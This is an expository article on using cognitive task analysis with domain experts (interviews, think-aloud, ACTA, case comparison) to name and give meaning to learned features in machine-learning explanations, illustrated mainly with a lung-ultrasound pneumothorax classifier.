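# Cognitive task analysis with domain experts to give meaning to the features in machine-learning explanations

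## Learned features, explanations and expert knowledge

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as an image or a patient's record, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. People who have to act on the output often want to know why the model produced it, and the field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining this. Most of these methods refer to features, which are properties of the input or quantities that the model computes from it. An explanation based on a patient's age is easy to understand, but one based on a quantity that emerged in training, and that nobody defined or named, is much harder. One way to find out what such a quantity represents is to consult domain experts, people skilled in the task that the model performs, such as radiologists or pathologists. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods that psychologists use to draw out what such experts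 know.

### Three kinds of feature in one ultrasound model

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. To check for one, a doctor can look for the pleural line on an ultrasound clip, which marks where the lung touches the chest wall. In a healthy lung, that line slides as the patient breathes. *Exploring the Utility of Self-Supervised Pretraining Strategies* (2023) notes that visible sliding excludes a pneumothorax in the area under the probe.

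Wen, Weber and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier for this task in *The Impact of an XAI-Augmented Approach on Binary Classification with Scarce Data*. They used 62 clips of about three seconds each, 30 from patients with a pneumothorax and 32 from patients without. The classifier works on blocks of five frames. An object detector first draws a box around the pleural line. A sparse coding model then represents the boxed region as a combination of a few patterns from a larger set and produces an activation map, which shows where the patterns occur. A small neural network uses these activations to classify the lung as sliding or not sliding.

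The input features here are the brightness values of the pixels. The box around the pleural line is a designed feature because people decided that the network should find the line, even though the network learned how to find it. The patterns in the sparse coding model are learned features. No person chose them, and the software identifies each one only by its index. Suppose a hypothetical Unit 37 responds to a bright horizontal line. It becomes a named feature once someone gives it a label and a description in the language of the domain. A designed feature can have such a label from the start.

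According to *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification* (2026), early lung ultrasound programs relied on handcrafted features and geometric assumptions, with detection of the pleural line as a key task, while more recent work uses representations that a network learns from ultrasound data.

Researchers do not agree on which part of a network to call a "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses of the word for single neurons, directions in the space of a network's activity, the units of a sparse autoencoder and the parts of a circuit. The choice matters for naming features. Ideally one feature would correspond to one neuron, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) puts it, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single name fits them. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites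 a model's internal activity as a large set of features with few active at once, is meant to avoid this problem. However, it can produce more features than any panel of experts could look through. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with about 34 million features on a single language model.

### What the reader sees when a feature has no name

Feature attribution, probably the most familiar kind of explanation, gives each feature a share of the output. The widely used method SHAP writes the model's output for one case as a sum:

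$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j z_j$$

Here $\phi_0$ is a baseline, $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_j$ is that feature's contribution. If the baseline score for "sliding" is 0.50, Unit 37 adds 0.30, Unit 12 adds 0.10 and Unit 4 subtracts 0.05, the total is 0.85. The doctor learns nothing about the lung from this breakdown.

A heat map over the image helps somewhat by showing where the evidence lies, but the viewer still has to work out what that evidence is. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the heat-map method Grad-CAM as a visual version of feature importance, with groups of pixels as the features.

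A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wonders how changes to the application would affect the recommendation. If the feature is income, the applicant knows what the change would be. The explanation "Had Unit 37 been 0.2 instead of 0.9, the output would have been 'no sliding'" has the same form, but nobody can picture the clip it describes or judge whether a scanner could record it.

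Concept-based explanations avoid the problem of unnamed features by starting with named concepts. For *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist grouped phrases from chest X-ray reports into 17 concepts, including "mass", "effusion" and "enlarged heart", and the researchers trained their model on them. The doctor sees only named concepts, but the explanation can't include a pattern outside the list, even one that might have been useful for the prediction.

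Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) generalise the point in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, arguing from work with domain experts in five fields that models are "only as interpretable as their features". In one of these fields, child-welfare screeners used a linear regression with more than 400 features, all made by hand and, unlike Unit 37, written in ordinary language. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust still came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation, so a feature evidently needs more than a name to be understood. Zytek and colleagues worked mostly with tabular data, and they say that images and text need a separate discussion. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) start from the same premise for explanations in prose, that users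 can follow an explanation only if they understand the features it cites.

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, built an interface in which people name the learned image features that a bird classifier responds to. Each explanation is then a list of these names, with "other" for any important activation that has no name. They assume, probably rightly, that an explanation made only of unnamed features is "not very useful for human consumption". Their research questions are about the names and the people who give them, and they did not test explanations with and without names on readers.

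### What "meaning" can refer to

Someone who asks what Unit 37 means may want any of three answers, and they come from different places.

One answer is a description of the input the unit responds to. For Unit 37, an engineer with patience but no medical training can produce this by running many clips through the model, picking those in which the unit is most active and describing what they share. These clips share a bright, roughly horizontal line. Templeton and colleagues test this kind of answer for specificity, which requires that the relevant concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active.

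Another answer is what the pattern corresponds to in the domain. For example, a bright horizontal line in a lung ultrasound may be the pleural line or an A-line, which is an echo of the pleural line that appears deeper in the image. Someone trained in ultrasound can tell them apart, but most engineers cannot, which is the main reason to bring in a domain expert.

The remaining answer is why the feature matters to the decision. Doctors look for the pleural line in both healthy and collapsed lungs, so the line alone does little to distinguish them. The diagnosis depends on whether the line moves. If Unit 37 responds to the line regardless of movement, "pleural line" is a correct name for it but gives the doctor no reason to believe either diagnosis.

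Zytek and colleagues similarly distinguish between readable, understandable and meaningful features. "Parents missing date of birth" is readable, unlike "x12", and understandable because it refers to something real. But by their definition it was not meaningful, because users had no reason to think it was related to the outcome. One child-welfare expert objected that the model treated it as lowering the risk to the child, "which I can't imagine is protective".

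Broniatowski describes a starker case, a model of risk for patients with pneumonia in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. The feature had a clear name and the direction of its effect was visible in the model, but explaining the effect took people who knew the hospital. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others, so the model had picked up the effect of the treatment.

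The asthma case also shows that "why it bears on the decision" covers both what the feature does inside the model and whether that is sound medicine. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a definition by Freiesleben that concerns only the model. Under this definition, part of a model represents a concept if it activates when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating that part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Engineers can test both conditions by experiment. An expert who looks at activation maps can help with the first but cannot see the second. Experiments on the model cannot establish that a clinical reason is a good one.

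### Interpretation and explanation in the NIST report

The central distinction in Broniatowski's report is between explanation and interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to a system's output, while an interpretation tells a person what the output means in context, given that person's goals and background knowledge. In his simplest example, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic.

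In Broniatowski's medical example, a model advises against antibiotics for a sore throat. The explanation lists the model's coefficients and the patient's values (fever, cough, swollen tonsils and so on) and shows that they add up to a 5–10% probability of bacterial illness. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help this patient, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. Every feature in the explanation has a plain name, but in Broniatowski's terms it is still an explanation and not an interpretation. So naming Unit 37 "pleural line" makes an explanation readable, but to get an interpretation, the doctor also needs to know what the line's movement implies for the patient.

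Support for this distinction comes from a review of experimental psychology, mainly fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the exact details of what they see and its gist, and prefer to base decisions on the gist. None of this evidence involves learned features. Broniatowski also expects readers' needs to differ. For example, a developer looking for a fault may want the mechanism, while a physician wants the bottom line. He points out that computer scientists often use the two words interchangeably, so a paper about "explanations" may concern either. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) also criticizes definitions that equate an explanation with the collection of features behind a decision, since people often demand more.

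### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. A cue is something that an expert notices and uses in a judgement. Sieck, in *What is Cognitive Task Analysis?*, cites a count of over 100 methods, which range from having experts think aloud during a task to going back over a difficult past case. In his account, the researcher typically reads up on the domain, draws out the expert's knowledge, searches the transcripts for cues, goals and decisions, arranges these in tables or diagrams, and uses them to build something, often a training course. One such analysis found that experienced paramedics recognised a heart attack before the full symptoms appeared from changes in skin tone, skin temperature, breathing and mental state. Smith, Zhang and MacLellan (2022), in *Do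 it Like the Doctor*, write that CTA suits ill-structured tasks, uncertain and changing conditions, and work that depends on complex perceptual learning and pattern recognition.

Much expertise is tacit, so just asking an expert for a list, though easier, may leave much of it out. Broniatowski writes that experts may not be aware of how they arrived at a result, even when they can say what they were trying to achieve. He mentions expert tennis players, who tended to justify their actions by the goals of the game, while novices focused more on the mechanics of particular moves.

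What experts report also depends on the task they are given. Smith and colleagues worked with two doctors, who both correctly diagnosed all twelve clips in the first study. Neither ranked the things they were looking at while diagnosing. When the researchers later showed them clips with a diagnosis attached, one doctor laid out an ordered series of checks, starting with the pleural line. Two doctors are too few to show how common this is, but the result suggests that a single direct question would have missed something.

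### Two routes to a named feature

Researchers can start with experts' cues and build features to match them. Smith and colleagues did part of this. They sorted the doctors' remarks into objects in the video, such as the pleural line, and visual characteristics of those objects, such as movement. Based on this, they recommended a model that first detects the line and then examines several frames in sequence, because a single frame cannot show movement. They built no model, so they could not measure accuracy or the quality of the resulting explanations. Starting with experts' cues is attractive because researchers name every feature before building it. But a detector built for "sliding" may pick up something else, such as motion of the probe, and the model may miss useful patterns that no expert mentioned.

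The alternative is to begin with the features that a model has already learned and ask people what they are. In the study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, five annotators sorted activation maps from pictures of 12 bird species into groups and named the groups. They described what they could see without trying to identify the species, so the study did not draw on ornithological skill. This approach covers what the model actually uses, but a learned feature may not match anything in the expert's vocabulary. For example, a unit that takes in five frames at once could respond to a line and its movement together, which the doctors treat as two separate cues. An expert who sees a highlighted patch may also give it a plausible name whether or not the name is right.

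Either way, researchers have to decide how to elicit cues that experts find hard to put into words, and how to check that a name fits the feature it labels. They also have to ask whether the people who use the explanations need the names, which probably depends on the task. *A Sim2Real Approach* distinguishes several tasks. In forward simulation, the user predicts the model's output, and a careful person could do that by adding up the contributions of Unit 37 and Unit 12 without knowing what either one represents. In the forbidden-features task, the user decides whether the model relied on something it was not allowed to use, and can't judge Unit 37 without knowing what it represents.

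## Interviewing and observing experts about the cues they use

Experts asked to list the cues they use are likely to leave some out, so researchers work through particular cases with them instead. The expert may be handling the case at the time, recalling it, or looking at one that the researcher shows them on a screen. How much researchers learn depends a good deal on preparation.

### Background reading and the choice of experts

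Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, advises researchers to begin with manuals, textbooks and technical reports. In his study of people who interpret aerial photographs, he first learned the basic terms of terrain analysis so that he wouldn't take up an expert's time with "What is limestone?" Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, writes that this preparation can take several weeks. An engineer who wants names for image features would need to know at least the standard names for the structures in the image and the common artefacts of the scanner.

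Reading won't supply the cues themselves. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would contain such a rule. He also suggests not reading the official procedures at first if the researcher plans to check the experts' reports against them later.

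Years of experience alone are not enough to identify an expert. Hoffman adapts the ranks of the craft guilds: a journeyman can do a day's work reliably without supervision, while an expert makes unusually accurate judgements, is highly regarded by peers and can deal with some rare or tough cases. He would place people on this scale by their career history, their measured performance and their colleagues' ratings, ideally using more than one. In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) used two of these for their fire commanders, who had at least ten years' experience and a recommendation from the local fire chief. A team that builds a diagnostic model can often measure performance with little extra work, since it already has labelled cases to test the experts on. This works only if the labels come from something more reliable than expert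 opinion, such as surgery or a later scan.

The experts also need to do the same job. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* and then dropped one whose role differed too much from the others'.

Militello and colleagues generally recommend three to five experts, and Montesanti, Bradley and colleagues (2026) cite the same range as a minimum in *Designing for implementation*. Neither team tested this rule of thumb. In *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 80 health studies and found only one whose main aim was to determine how many experts a protocol needs, and one that measured how much each further interview added. A team can measure this for itself by counting the new cues in each interview, and stop when there are hardly any.

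### Choosing a method and cases

Swaby and colleagues found that the critical decision method, an interview about one past case, was the most common method in the studies they reviewed (36 studies). Another 30 used what the reviewers call CTA interviews, and one used both. Eleven used hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a task into steps and substeps, and four used think-aloud. More than half (42) combined several sources of data, and 27 included observation.

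These counts are a poor guide to what works for naming image features. Thirty of the studies come from surgery and only one from pathology. The reviewers excluded studies in simulated settings, which may have ruled out some in which experts read stored images. They also did not assess the quality of the studies they included.

It is better to choose a method based on the kind of knowledge the team lacks. If the team has no vocabulary for what the experts see, asking them to think aloud as they work is a good start. If it has the words but does not know when they stop applying, it needs to interview experts about difficult past cases. If experts recognise things at a glance and cannot say how, asking them to compare cases may help.

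The expert supplies the case in the critical decision method, but the researcher usually has to find cases for the other methods. Militello and colleagues recommend using an existing scenario, for example from a training course, because writing a good one is likely to require its own cognitive task analysis. They found to their surprise that realism was not important as long as the case was challenging, and that a page of text was sometimes enough. This finding probably does not apply to images, where the cue may be a faint texture that compression removes.

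Including routine cases alongside hard ones is also useful, because a learned feature may respond to something so ordinary that no expert would mention it when the diagnosis is in doubt. Researchers looked at routine events in 64 of the 80 studies in the health review. Showing every expert the same cases lets researchers distinguish differences between experts from differences between cases.

### Think-aloud

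A think-aloud session usually runs as follows:

1. The expert practises on an unrelated problem until talking while working feels normal.
2. The researcher presents the first case with an instruction such as "Tell me everything you are thinking as you look at this."
3. The researcher stays quiet, and after a long silence says only "Please keep talking."
4. Once the expert has reached a judgement, the researcher may go back over the case with questions such as "You said 'that looks wrong'. What were you looking at?"
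5. The researcher transcribes the recording, divides it into short segments and marks the cues in each.

Interviewers should leave questions about reasons until step 4, since an expert who has to justify each step of the task may start to look for things that are easy to justify. The recording should include the screen and pointer as well as the voice, because a transcript alone doesn't show what an expert means by "this bit here".

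The main result for naming features is a set of cue words in the expert's own language, each tied to a place in the image. The transcript also shows the order in which the expert mentioned the cues, but this is only a rough guide to the order of attention, because an expert can glance at something without saying so.

Think-aloud sessions take little of the expert's time, perhaps a few minutes per image, but coding the transcripts is laborious. The method suits work that a person does alone and at reading pace. It fails when recognition is so fast that the expert says "pneumothorax" after one second and has nothing to add. It is also awkward in work that already requires talking, such as leading a trauma team.

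### The critical decision method

A critical decision interview takes several passes, and the first is to choose a case. The interviewer might ask, "Can you think of a scan where your experience made the difference?" Militello writes that this step is particularly hard for new interviewers because the case has to be both challenging and relevant to the study. Hoffman offers a shorter version, the recent case walkthrough, which begins with "Please walk me through your most recent problem."

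In the second pass, the interviewer lists each event in the account with its time, then goes through this timeline with the expert, who corrects it and adds what is missing.

In the next step, deepening, the interviewer goes through the timeline one entry at a time and asks about the judgement behind each. Hoffman's questions include "What information did you need or use to make this judgment?" and "How did this case relate to typical cases you have encountered?" He also has the interviewer ask where the information came from and what the expert did with it.

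In the last pass, the interviewer asks what-if questions that change one fact and keep the rest of the case the same. For a lung scan, these could be "If the line had been just as bright but had moved, what would you have concluded?" and "What would a trainee have made of this?" The first question tests whether a cue affected the decision or the expert merely noticed it. The second brings out cues that the expert has learned to see through experience.

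The method is good at finding exceptions and showing what a cue implies for the decision. It is weaker on visual detail, since few people can recall exactly how an image looked months ago. Retrieving the original scan helps. A single incident can take up to two hours, according to Militello, and the interviewer needs practice, so teams should probably reserve the method for cases that ordinary sessions leave unexplained.

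Militello also summarises the evidence on its reliability and validity. In one study, people who had described an incident gave the same account three and five months later. In other work, nurses who had not taken part in the interviews judged the findings to be accurate, useful and specific, and the findings included aspects of nursing skill missing from the existing training materials. This is decent evidence that the accounts are stable and that other experts recognise them. But a stable account can still be wrong about what caused a judgement. For example, a nurse might cite a patient's colour every time when she was actually reacting to the patient's breathing.

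Hepenstal and colleagues used the method to guide the design of an AI system. One interviewer asked six defence intelligence analysts to describe their role and a typical day, then go through one memorable analysis task from start to end. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, starting with the stages of an existing model of how criminal intelligence analysts make decisions. The researcher also drew a diagram for each analyst, linking every statement in it to the moment in the interview it came from. Each analyst checked their own diagram.

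The analysts said they recognised what a task required from cues such as who had asked for the product, small changes against the usual picture and remarks from colleagues. Several of these cues are not in the reports that an AI system would process. The same will happen with images. A doctor may rely on how the patient looks in bed, but if a model has only the scan, none of its features can represent that, even if doctors mention it often.

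The interviews also pointed to a risk of automation. Analysts learn what is normal by reading many reports, so software that extracts names and places for them could leave them less able to notice anything unusual. Hepenstal and colleagues identified this risk by asking how analysts develop their expertise, a question that an interviewer interested only in cue words would not have asked.

### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

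Militello and colleagues developed Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) for the US Navy, which wanted course designers without a background in psychology to be able to interview experts. ACTA consists of three interviews and a table for the results.

The task diagram is the shortest interview, taking 20 minutes or less by Militello's estimate. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and then say which take the most skill. The interview originally opened with "Please decompose this task into subtasks." Inexperienced interviewers got lost in details, so Militello and colleagues changed the opening to "Think about what you do when you...", followed by the name of the task. The diagram shows a feature-naming team which part of the task to spend time on, but it yields hardly any cue words.

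The knowledge audit collects short examples of expertise. Each question concerns one kind of skill that earlier research had found in experts. Gore, Banks and McDowall (2018) print a version of the list in *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight*. Three of the questions seem especially useful for image features:

- The one on noticing asks for a time when part of a situation "just 'popped' out at you".
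- The one on anomalies asks for an instance when the expert "spotted a deviation from the norm".
- The one on equipment asks when the equipment pointed one way and the expert's own judgement another.

The equipment question can bring up artefacts, which experts have trained themselves to ignore but a model may well have learned to respond to. After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used, and then why a novice would find this hard. Militello and colleagues settled on that order because interviewers became confused when they had to switch back and forth between the expert's view and the novice's. Gore and colleagues allow up to two hours for the audit.

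In the simulation interview, the researcher gives the expert a challenging case. The expert works through it and lists the main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is going on, what information led them to think so, and what errors an inexperienced person would make. The interviewer asks about actions before the assessment because people tend to tell stories in that order. This interview is probably the part of ACTA that best suits image models, since the case can be an image from the model's data.

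Finally, the researcher puts the results of all the interviews into a cognitive demands table. Two rows from the firefighting interviews of Militello and colleagues, slightly shortened, show what one contains:

| Difficult element | Why it is difficult | Common error | Cues and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims in a burning building | There is a lot of noise, including the firefighter's own breathing | Mistaking one's own breathing for a victim's | Both partners stop, hold their breath and listen for crying, talking or things being knocked over |
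| Knowing where to search after an explosion | Other training teaches people to start at the source and work outwards | Starting at the source | Start where victims are most likely to be; check the safety sheets for dangerous chemicals |

Crying is a cue that a model could detect in a recording. Most of the second row is strategy, which is useful for training firefighters but doesn't help name a learned feature. A team naming features can expect to discard much of such a table, or to keep that material for explaining why a feature matters. Militello and colleagues say the headings are not fixed, so the team could add a column for where in the image the cue appears.

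### How well Applied Cognitive Task Analysis worked

Militello and colleagues tested the method with 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the domain they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders and eleven interviewed Navy technicians who analyse radar and other electronic signals. In each domain the researchers matched the students by age, gender and education, then randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups attended a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis. One group then had a six-hour workshop on ACTA, and the other prepared its own questions. Each student led one interview and observed another, then had four hours to fill in a cognitive demands table and write training materials.

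The eleven students who used ACTA did well by most measures. Raters classed 92% of the items in their firefighting tables and 94% in their electronic-warfare tables as cognitive, meaning that they concerned a mental skill or challenge rather than a plain fact or action. Firefighting experts estimated that 95% of the information was likely to be known only to experienced people, and electronic-warfare experts estimated 90%.

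Accuracy was less even, with an expert rating 92% of the firefighting learning objectives as accurate but only 54% of the electronic-warfare ones. In several cases the electronic-warfare raters knew what the student must have meant, but the wording was wrong. This is probably the study's most relevant result for anyone who wants to name features, because the wording is what they produce. It is a reason to do more background reading, and to show the expert the final wording as well as record the interview.

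Militello and colleagues were surprised to find so few differences between the two groups. The ACTA students felt more confident about leading an interview, averaging 4.18 on a five-point scale against 3.25, but both groups received high ratings for the quality of their materials. The groups were small and the students within each varied a lot, so the study could have missed a real difference. The introduction had also taught everyone how to fill in a cognitive demands table, and some students in the other group may have built their interviews around it. Militello's later summary of the evaluation gives the good results but leaves out the comparison.

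The study supports the claim that beginners can get relevant knowledge out of experts after a day of training. It gives little reason to think that the ACTA questions are better than questions the interviewer makes up after two hours of instruction on what expertise is and what the table should contain. Nobody in the study built a model or named a feature, and Militello and colleagues did not test whether the materials improved anyone's training. They suspect that ACTA gathers more superficial information than the critical decision method, but had no way to measure what it misses.

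Even this simplified method takes time. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that small projects may lack the time and expertise for a formal task analysis. They add that even when interviews reveal tacit knowledge, the rules for applying it are often hard to define.

### Sorting and comparing cases

All the methods so far require experts to describe what they see. In a comparison task, they start by just noticing a difference, and then describe it. The researcher shows the expert three cases and asks, "Which two of these are most alike, and how does the third differ?" Suppose the expert pairs two ultrasound clips because "the line shimmers" and says that in the third it is "dead". The researcher records "shimmers" and "dead" as the two ends of one distinction, asks the expert to point to what shimmers, and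 moves on to another three cases. When the expert stops coming up with new distinctions, they place every case somewhere between the two ends of each distinction.

In sorting, a looser variant, the expert puts a set of images into piles, says what each pile has in common, and then sorts the images again on a different basis.

Comparison gives sharper material for names than an interview does, since every cue comes with its opposite and with examples of both. It also brings out distinctions that experts make without having a standard term for them. An image that fits no pile may be an exception worth asking about. On the other hand, the procedure gives no order of attention and little about what a distinction means for the patient. The number of possible comparisons also grows fast. With twelve clips there are

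$$\binom{12}{3} = 220$$

sets of three, which at one minute each would take over three and a half hours, so the researcher has to pick a small selection. That selection limits what the expert can find, because nobody will mention movement if the line moves in all three clips.

Experts may also group images by something unrelated to the diagnosis, such as brightness or the make of the scanner. The researcher can ask them to compare the cases "as you would for a diagnosis", but it may be worth recording the irrelevant grouping too, since a model could have learned the same grouping. Sorting is not among the methods that Swaby and colleagues list, so health researchers have little experience using it to study clinical decisions.

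### Combining methods and keeping a record

Montesanti and colleagues studied how staff at two Canadian trauma centres recognise injuries caused by a patient's partner. They used the critical decision method for critical or unusual cases and ACTA for routine work. After walking through both units, they held 90-minute group interviews by video with nine people in all, including surgeons, nurse practitioners and social workers. Their questions included "What cues were you looking for?" and "What knowledge guided your decision?" The participants helped draw maps of their knowledge and later gave feedback on them.

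Using routine cases to find the ordinary cues and unusual cases to find the exceptions makes sense for feature naming as well. The group format is harder to recommend, because ninety minutes shared among several people leaves far less time per case than the two hours a critical decision interview can take with one person, and a social worker may hesitate to contradict a surgeon. Much of what the groups produced concerned workflow, teamwork and hospital support, which Montesanti and colleagues needed to plan a screening programme but which would not help anyone label a feature.

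Whatever the method, the record must preserve the expert's words. Militello recommends a dedicated note-taker to catch whatever does not fit the tables. Otherwise, cues can be hard to compare, as happened in the evaluation of ACTA. Militello and colleagues tried to check whether different students had found the same cues, but one had written "look of the smoke" and another "color and movement of smoke". Raters had to guess so often whether two entries matched that the researchers gave up the analysis. The students could have prevented this by asking one more question, "What about the look of it?" A team naming features should keep asking such questions until the answer is something a person could point to.

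The record of each cue should include the expert's exact phrase, the case, the place or moment in the image, and the question that came before the phrase. Two people should independently code at least part of the transcripts, as in the trauma study. With a single coder, as in the study of intelligence analysts, it is hard to know how much the themes depend on that person.

### How elicitation goes wrong

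Experts leave out routine steps. Swaby and colleagues write that verbal accounts may omit up to 70% of the components and decisions needed to perform a task, citing a study of how clinicians teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure to open the airway through the neck. That is an upper figure from one surgical procedure, and nobody should assume that it holds for reading images. It does help to show why the number of experts matters. If every expert independently left out 70% of the cues, the share that at least one of $n$ experts mentioned would be

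$$1 - 0.7^n$$

which is about 66% for three experts and 83% for five. The real figures are likely to be worse, because omissions are not independent: the steps that one expert no longer notices are often the ones that none of them notice. In a transcript, the sign of an omission is a jump from the first glance to the conclusion. Interviewing a sixth expert may not fill the gap. It can be more useful to watch the work, or to have a trainee attempt the task from the transcript and see where they get stuck.

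Experts also give textbook reasons, such as "you would look for sliding" when the interviewer asked what they saw in a particular clip. Militello regards anchoring the interview in a real experience as an important way to get accurate detail, and asking "And here?" is often enough to bring the expert back to the case. Sometimes experts give the textbook answer out of caution. Hoffman points out that practitioners in complex work use strategies that depart from what they are supposed to do, and they may not want to admit to these on tape.

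Experts may disagree because their work differs, because they word things differently, or because one of them has made a mistake. In the ACTA evaluation, the two electronic-warfare experts agreed on the importance of only 34% of the students' changes to the training manual. The researchers asked why and learned that the two had served on different types of ship, where the job can be very different. Averaging their ratings would have hidden this difference. Hepenstal and colleagues noted which analysts supported each statement. With a record like that, a team can go back to two radiologists who use different words and find out whether they see different things.

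Status can distort an interview too. Gore and colleagues trained 25 engineers at a petroleum-additives company to interview their expert colleagues. One group got little from its interviewee, whose answers were described as monosyllabic and at points condescending, although the interviewee was confident of having given "robust" information. Those involved attributed this to a perceived difference in seniority. Short answers from a senior expert may therefore reflect the pairing more than the task, and it is worth trying a different interviewer before concluding that the expert has nothing to report.

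Finally, experts pick up the interviewer's wording. If the interviewer asks "Did you see the sliding?", "sliding" will turn up in the answers whether or not the expert thinks in those terms. Published question lists can also lead the expert. Hoffman's includes "Did you make a spatial picture in your head?", which is easy to say yes to. The transcript shows who used each cue word first, so whoever codes it, whether a person or a language model, should mark this and give less weight to words that came from the interviewer.

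## Turning expert interviews into named model features

Before a model can use what an expert says in an interview, researchers have to mark the cues in the transcript, merge different words for the same cue and define each one. They can then write a program that computes the cue or train a detector to find it. The lung-ultrasound study by Smith and colleagues describes the early steps in enough detail to show where information gets lost.

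### Coding what two doctors said

The two doctors, given the pseudonyms Alex and Victor, thought aloud over Zoom in two sessions of six clips each. Half the clips in each session came from patients with a pneumothorax. The doctors saw the clips in random order and did not know the diagnoses. The first session used public clips and served as a warm-up, while the second used clips from Brooke Army Medical Center, a US military hospital. The researchers spoke only to ask a doctor to keep talking when he had paused for more than three to five seconds. At the end, they also asked the doctors to clarify some of their terms.

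Smith and colleagues corrected the automatic transcripts, then picked out keywords and concepts. One doctor complained that everything in the picture was shifting, pointed to four places along the line and concluded, "I don't see independent movement. I don't see vertical artifacts." The researchers drew the concepts "movement" and "vertical artifacts" from this remark.

The coding lost two important details. The doctor distinguished movement of the line from a shift of the whole picture, but the code dropped the word "independent". He also said that both things were missing, but the researchers recorded only whether a doctor mentioned a concept, not whether he saw it. The code "Independent movement of the pleural line: absent" would have kept both details.

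Smith and colleagues ended up with twelve concepts. Five are objects in the video: the pleural line, anatomical landmarks such as ribs, A-lines, B-lines (bright vertical streaks below the pleural line) and Z-lines (shorter, fainter streaks). The other seven are visual characteristics: movement, horizontal sliding, lung pulse, lung points, vertical artifacts, vertical reverberation and acoustic shadowing. They tabulated which doctor mentioned which concept in each clip. Their totals for five of the concepts, each out of six clips, were:

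| Concept | Alex, sliding | Alex, no sliding | Victor, sliding | Victor, no sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural line | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Movement | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B-line | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lung pulse | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Vertical reverberation | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Lung pulse is an up-and-down movement of the pleural line in time with the heartbeat. Smith and colleagues write that Alex mentioned lung pulse and vertical reverberation in the "no sliding" clips because these signs appear only when a pneumothorax is likely. But both doctors also mentioned vertical reverberation in three "sliding" clips, and Alex later said that either sign rules out a pneumothorax. The contradiction may come from counting mentions, since a doctor who sees no sliding goes on to look for a pulse and talks about it whether or not he finds one.

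### Merging words and writing definitions

The doctors' "vertical artifacts" in one session and "vertical reverberation" in the other are probably the same thing. Smith and colleagues seem to have treated them as one, since their totals fit only if the two are added together, which would leave eleven concepts rather than twelve. "Movement", "horizontal sliding" and "lung pulse" also overlap, but merging them would be a mistake because sliding and pulse are different kinds of movement with different causes. A team can decide whether to merge two terms by asking an expert for a clip that shows one without the other. If no expert can find one, the team can probably merge the terms.

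Each remaining term needs a written definition. One for lung sliding, pieced together from the doctors' remarks, might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The pleural line moves from side to side relative to the tissue above it, in time with breathing |
| Example | The line shimmers along its whole length while the muscle above stays still |
| Counterexamples | The whole picture shifts together; the line moves only up and down, in time with the heartbeat |
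| Unclear case | Only part of the line slides |
| Needed from the clip | Several consecutive frames with the pleural line in view |

The counterexamples are especially useful, because each one describes something that a detector could mistake for sliding. They also help with the computation. Suppose that software can follow one point on the pleural line and another in the muscle above it. A program could then measure sliding as

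$$s = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left|(p_{t+1}-p_t)-(m_{t+1}-m_t)\right|$$

where $p_t$ and $m_t$ are the horizontal positions of the two points in frame $t$, and $T$ is the number of frames. If the probe slips and both points move three pixels per frame, $s$ is 0. A feature built from the code "movement" would have the value 3 for the same clip and suggest a healthy lung.

Tracking points in a grainy ultrasound clip is hard, so a team may instead have people label clips according to the definition and train a detector on the labels. The team would still have to check what the detector responds to.

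### Asking doctors to explain a wrong diagnosis

In their second study, Smith and colleagues labeled four clips from four patients, swapped two of the labels, and asked the doctors to explain each label.

| True label | Label shown | Alex | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | Sliding | Saw a lung pulse rather than sliding; suspicious | Saw a lung pulse rather than sliding; suspicious |
| No sliding | Sliding | Saw 80% no sliding; suspected a pneumothorax | Saw mostly no sliding; wanted more information |
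| No sliding | No sliding | Agreed quickly | Agreed quickly |
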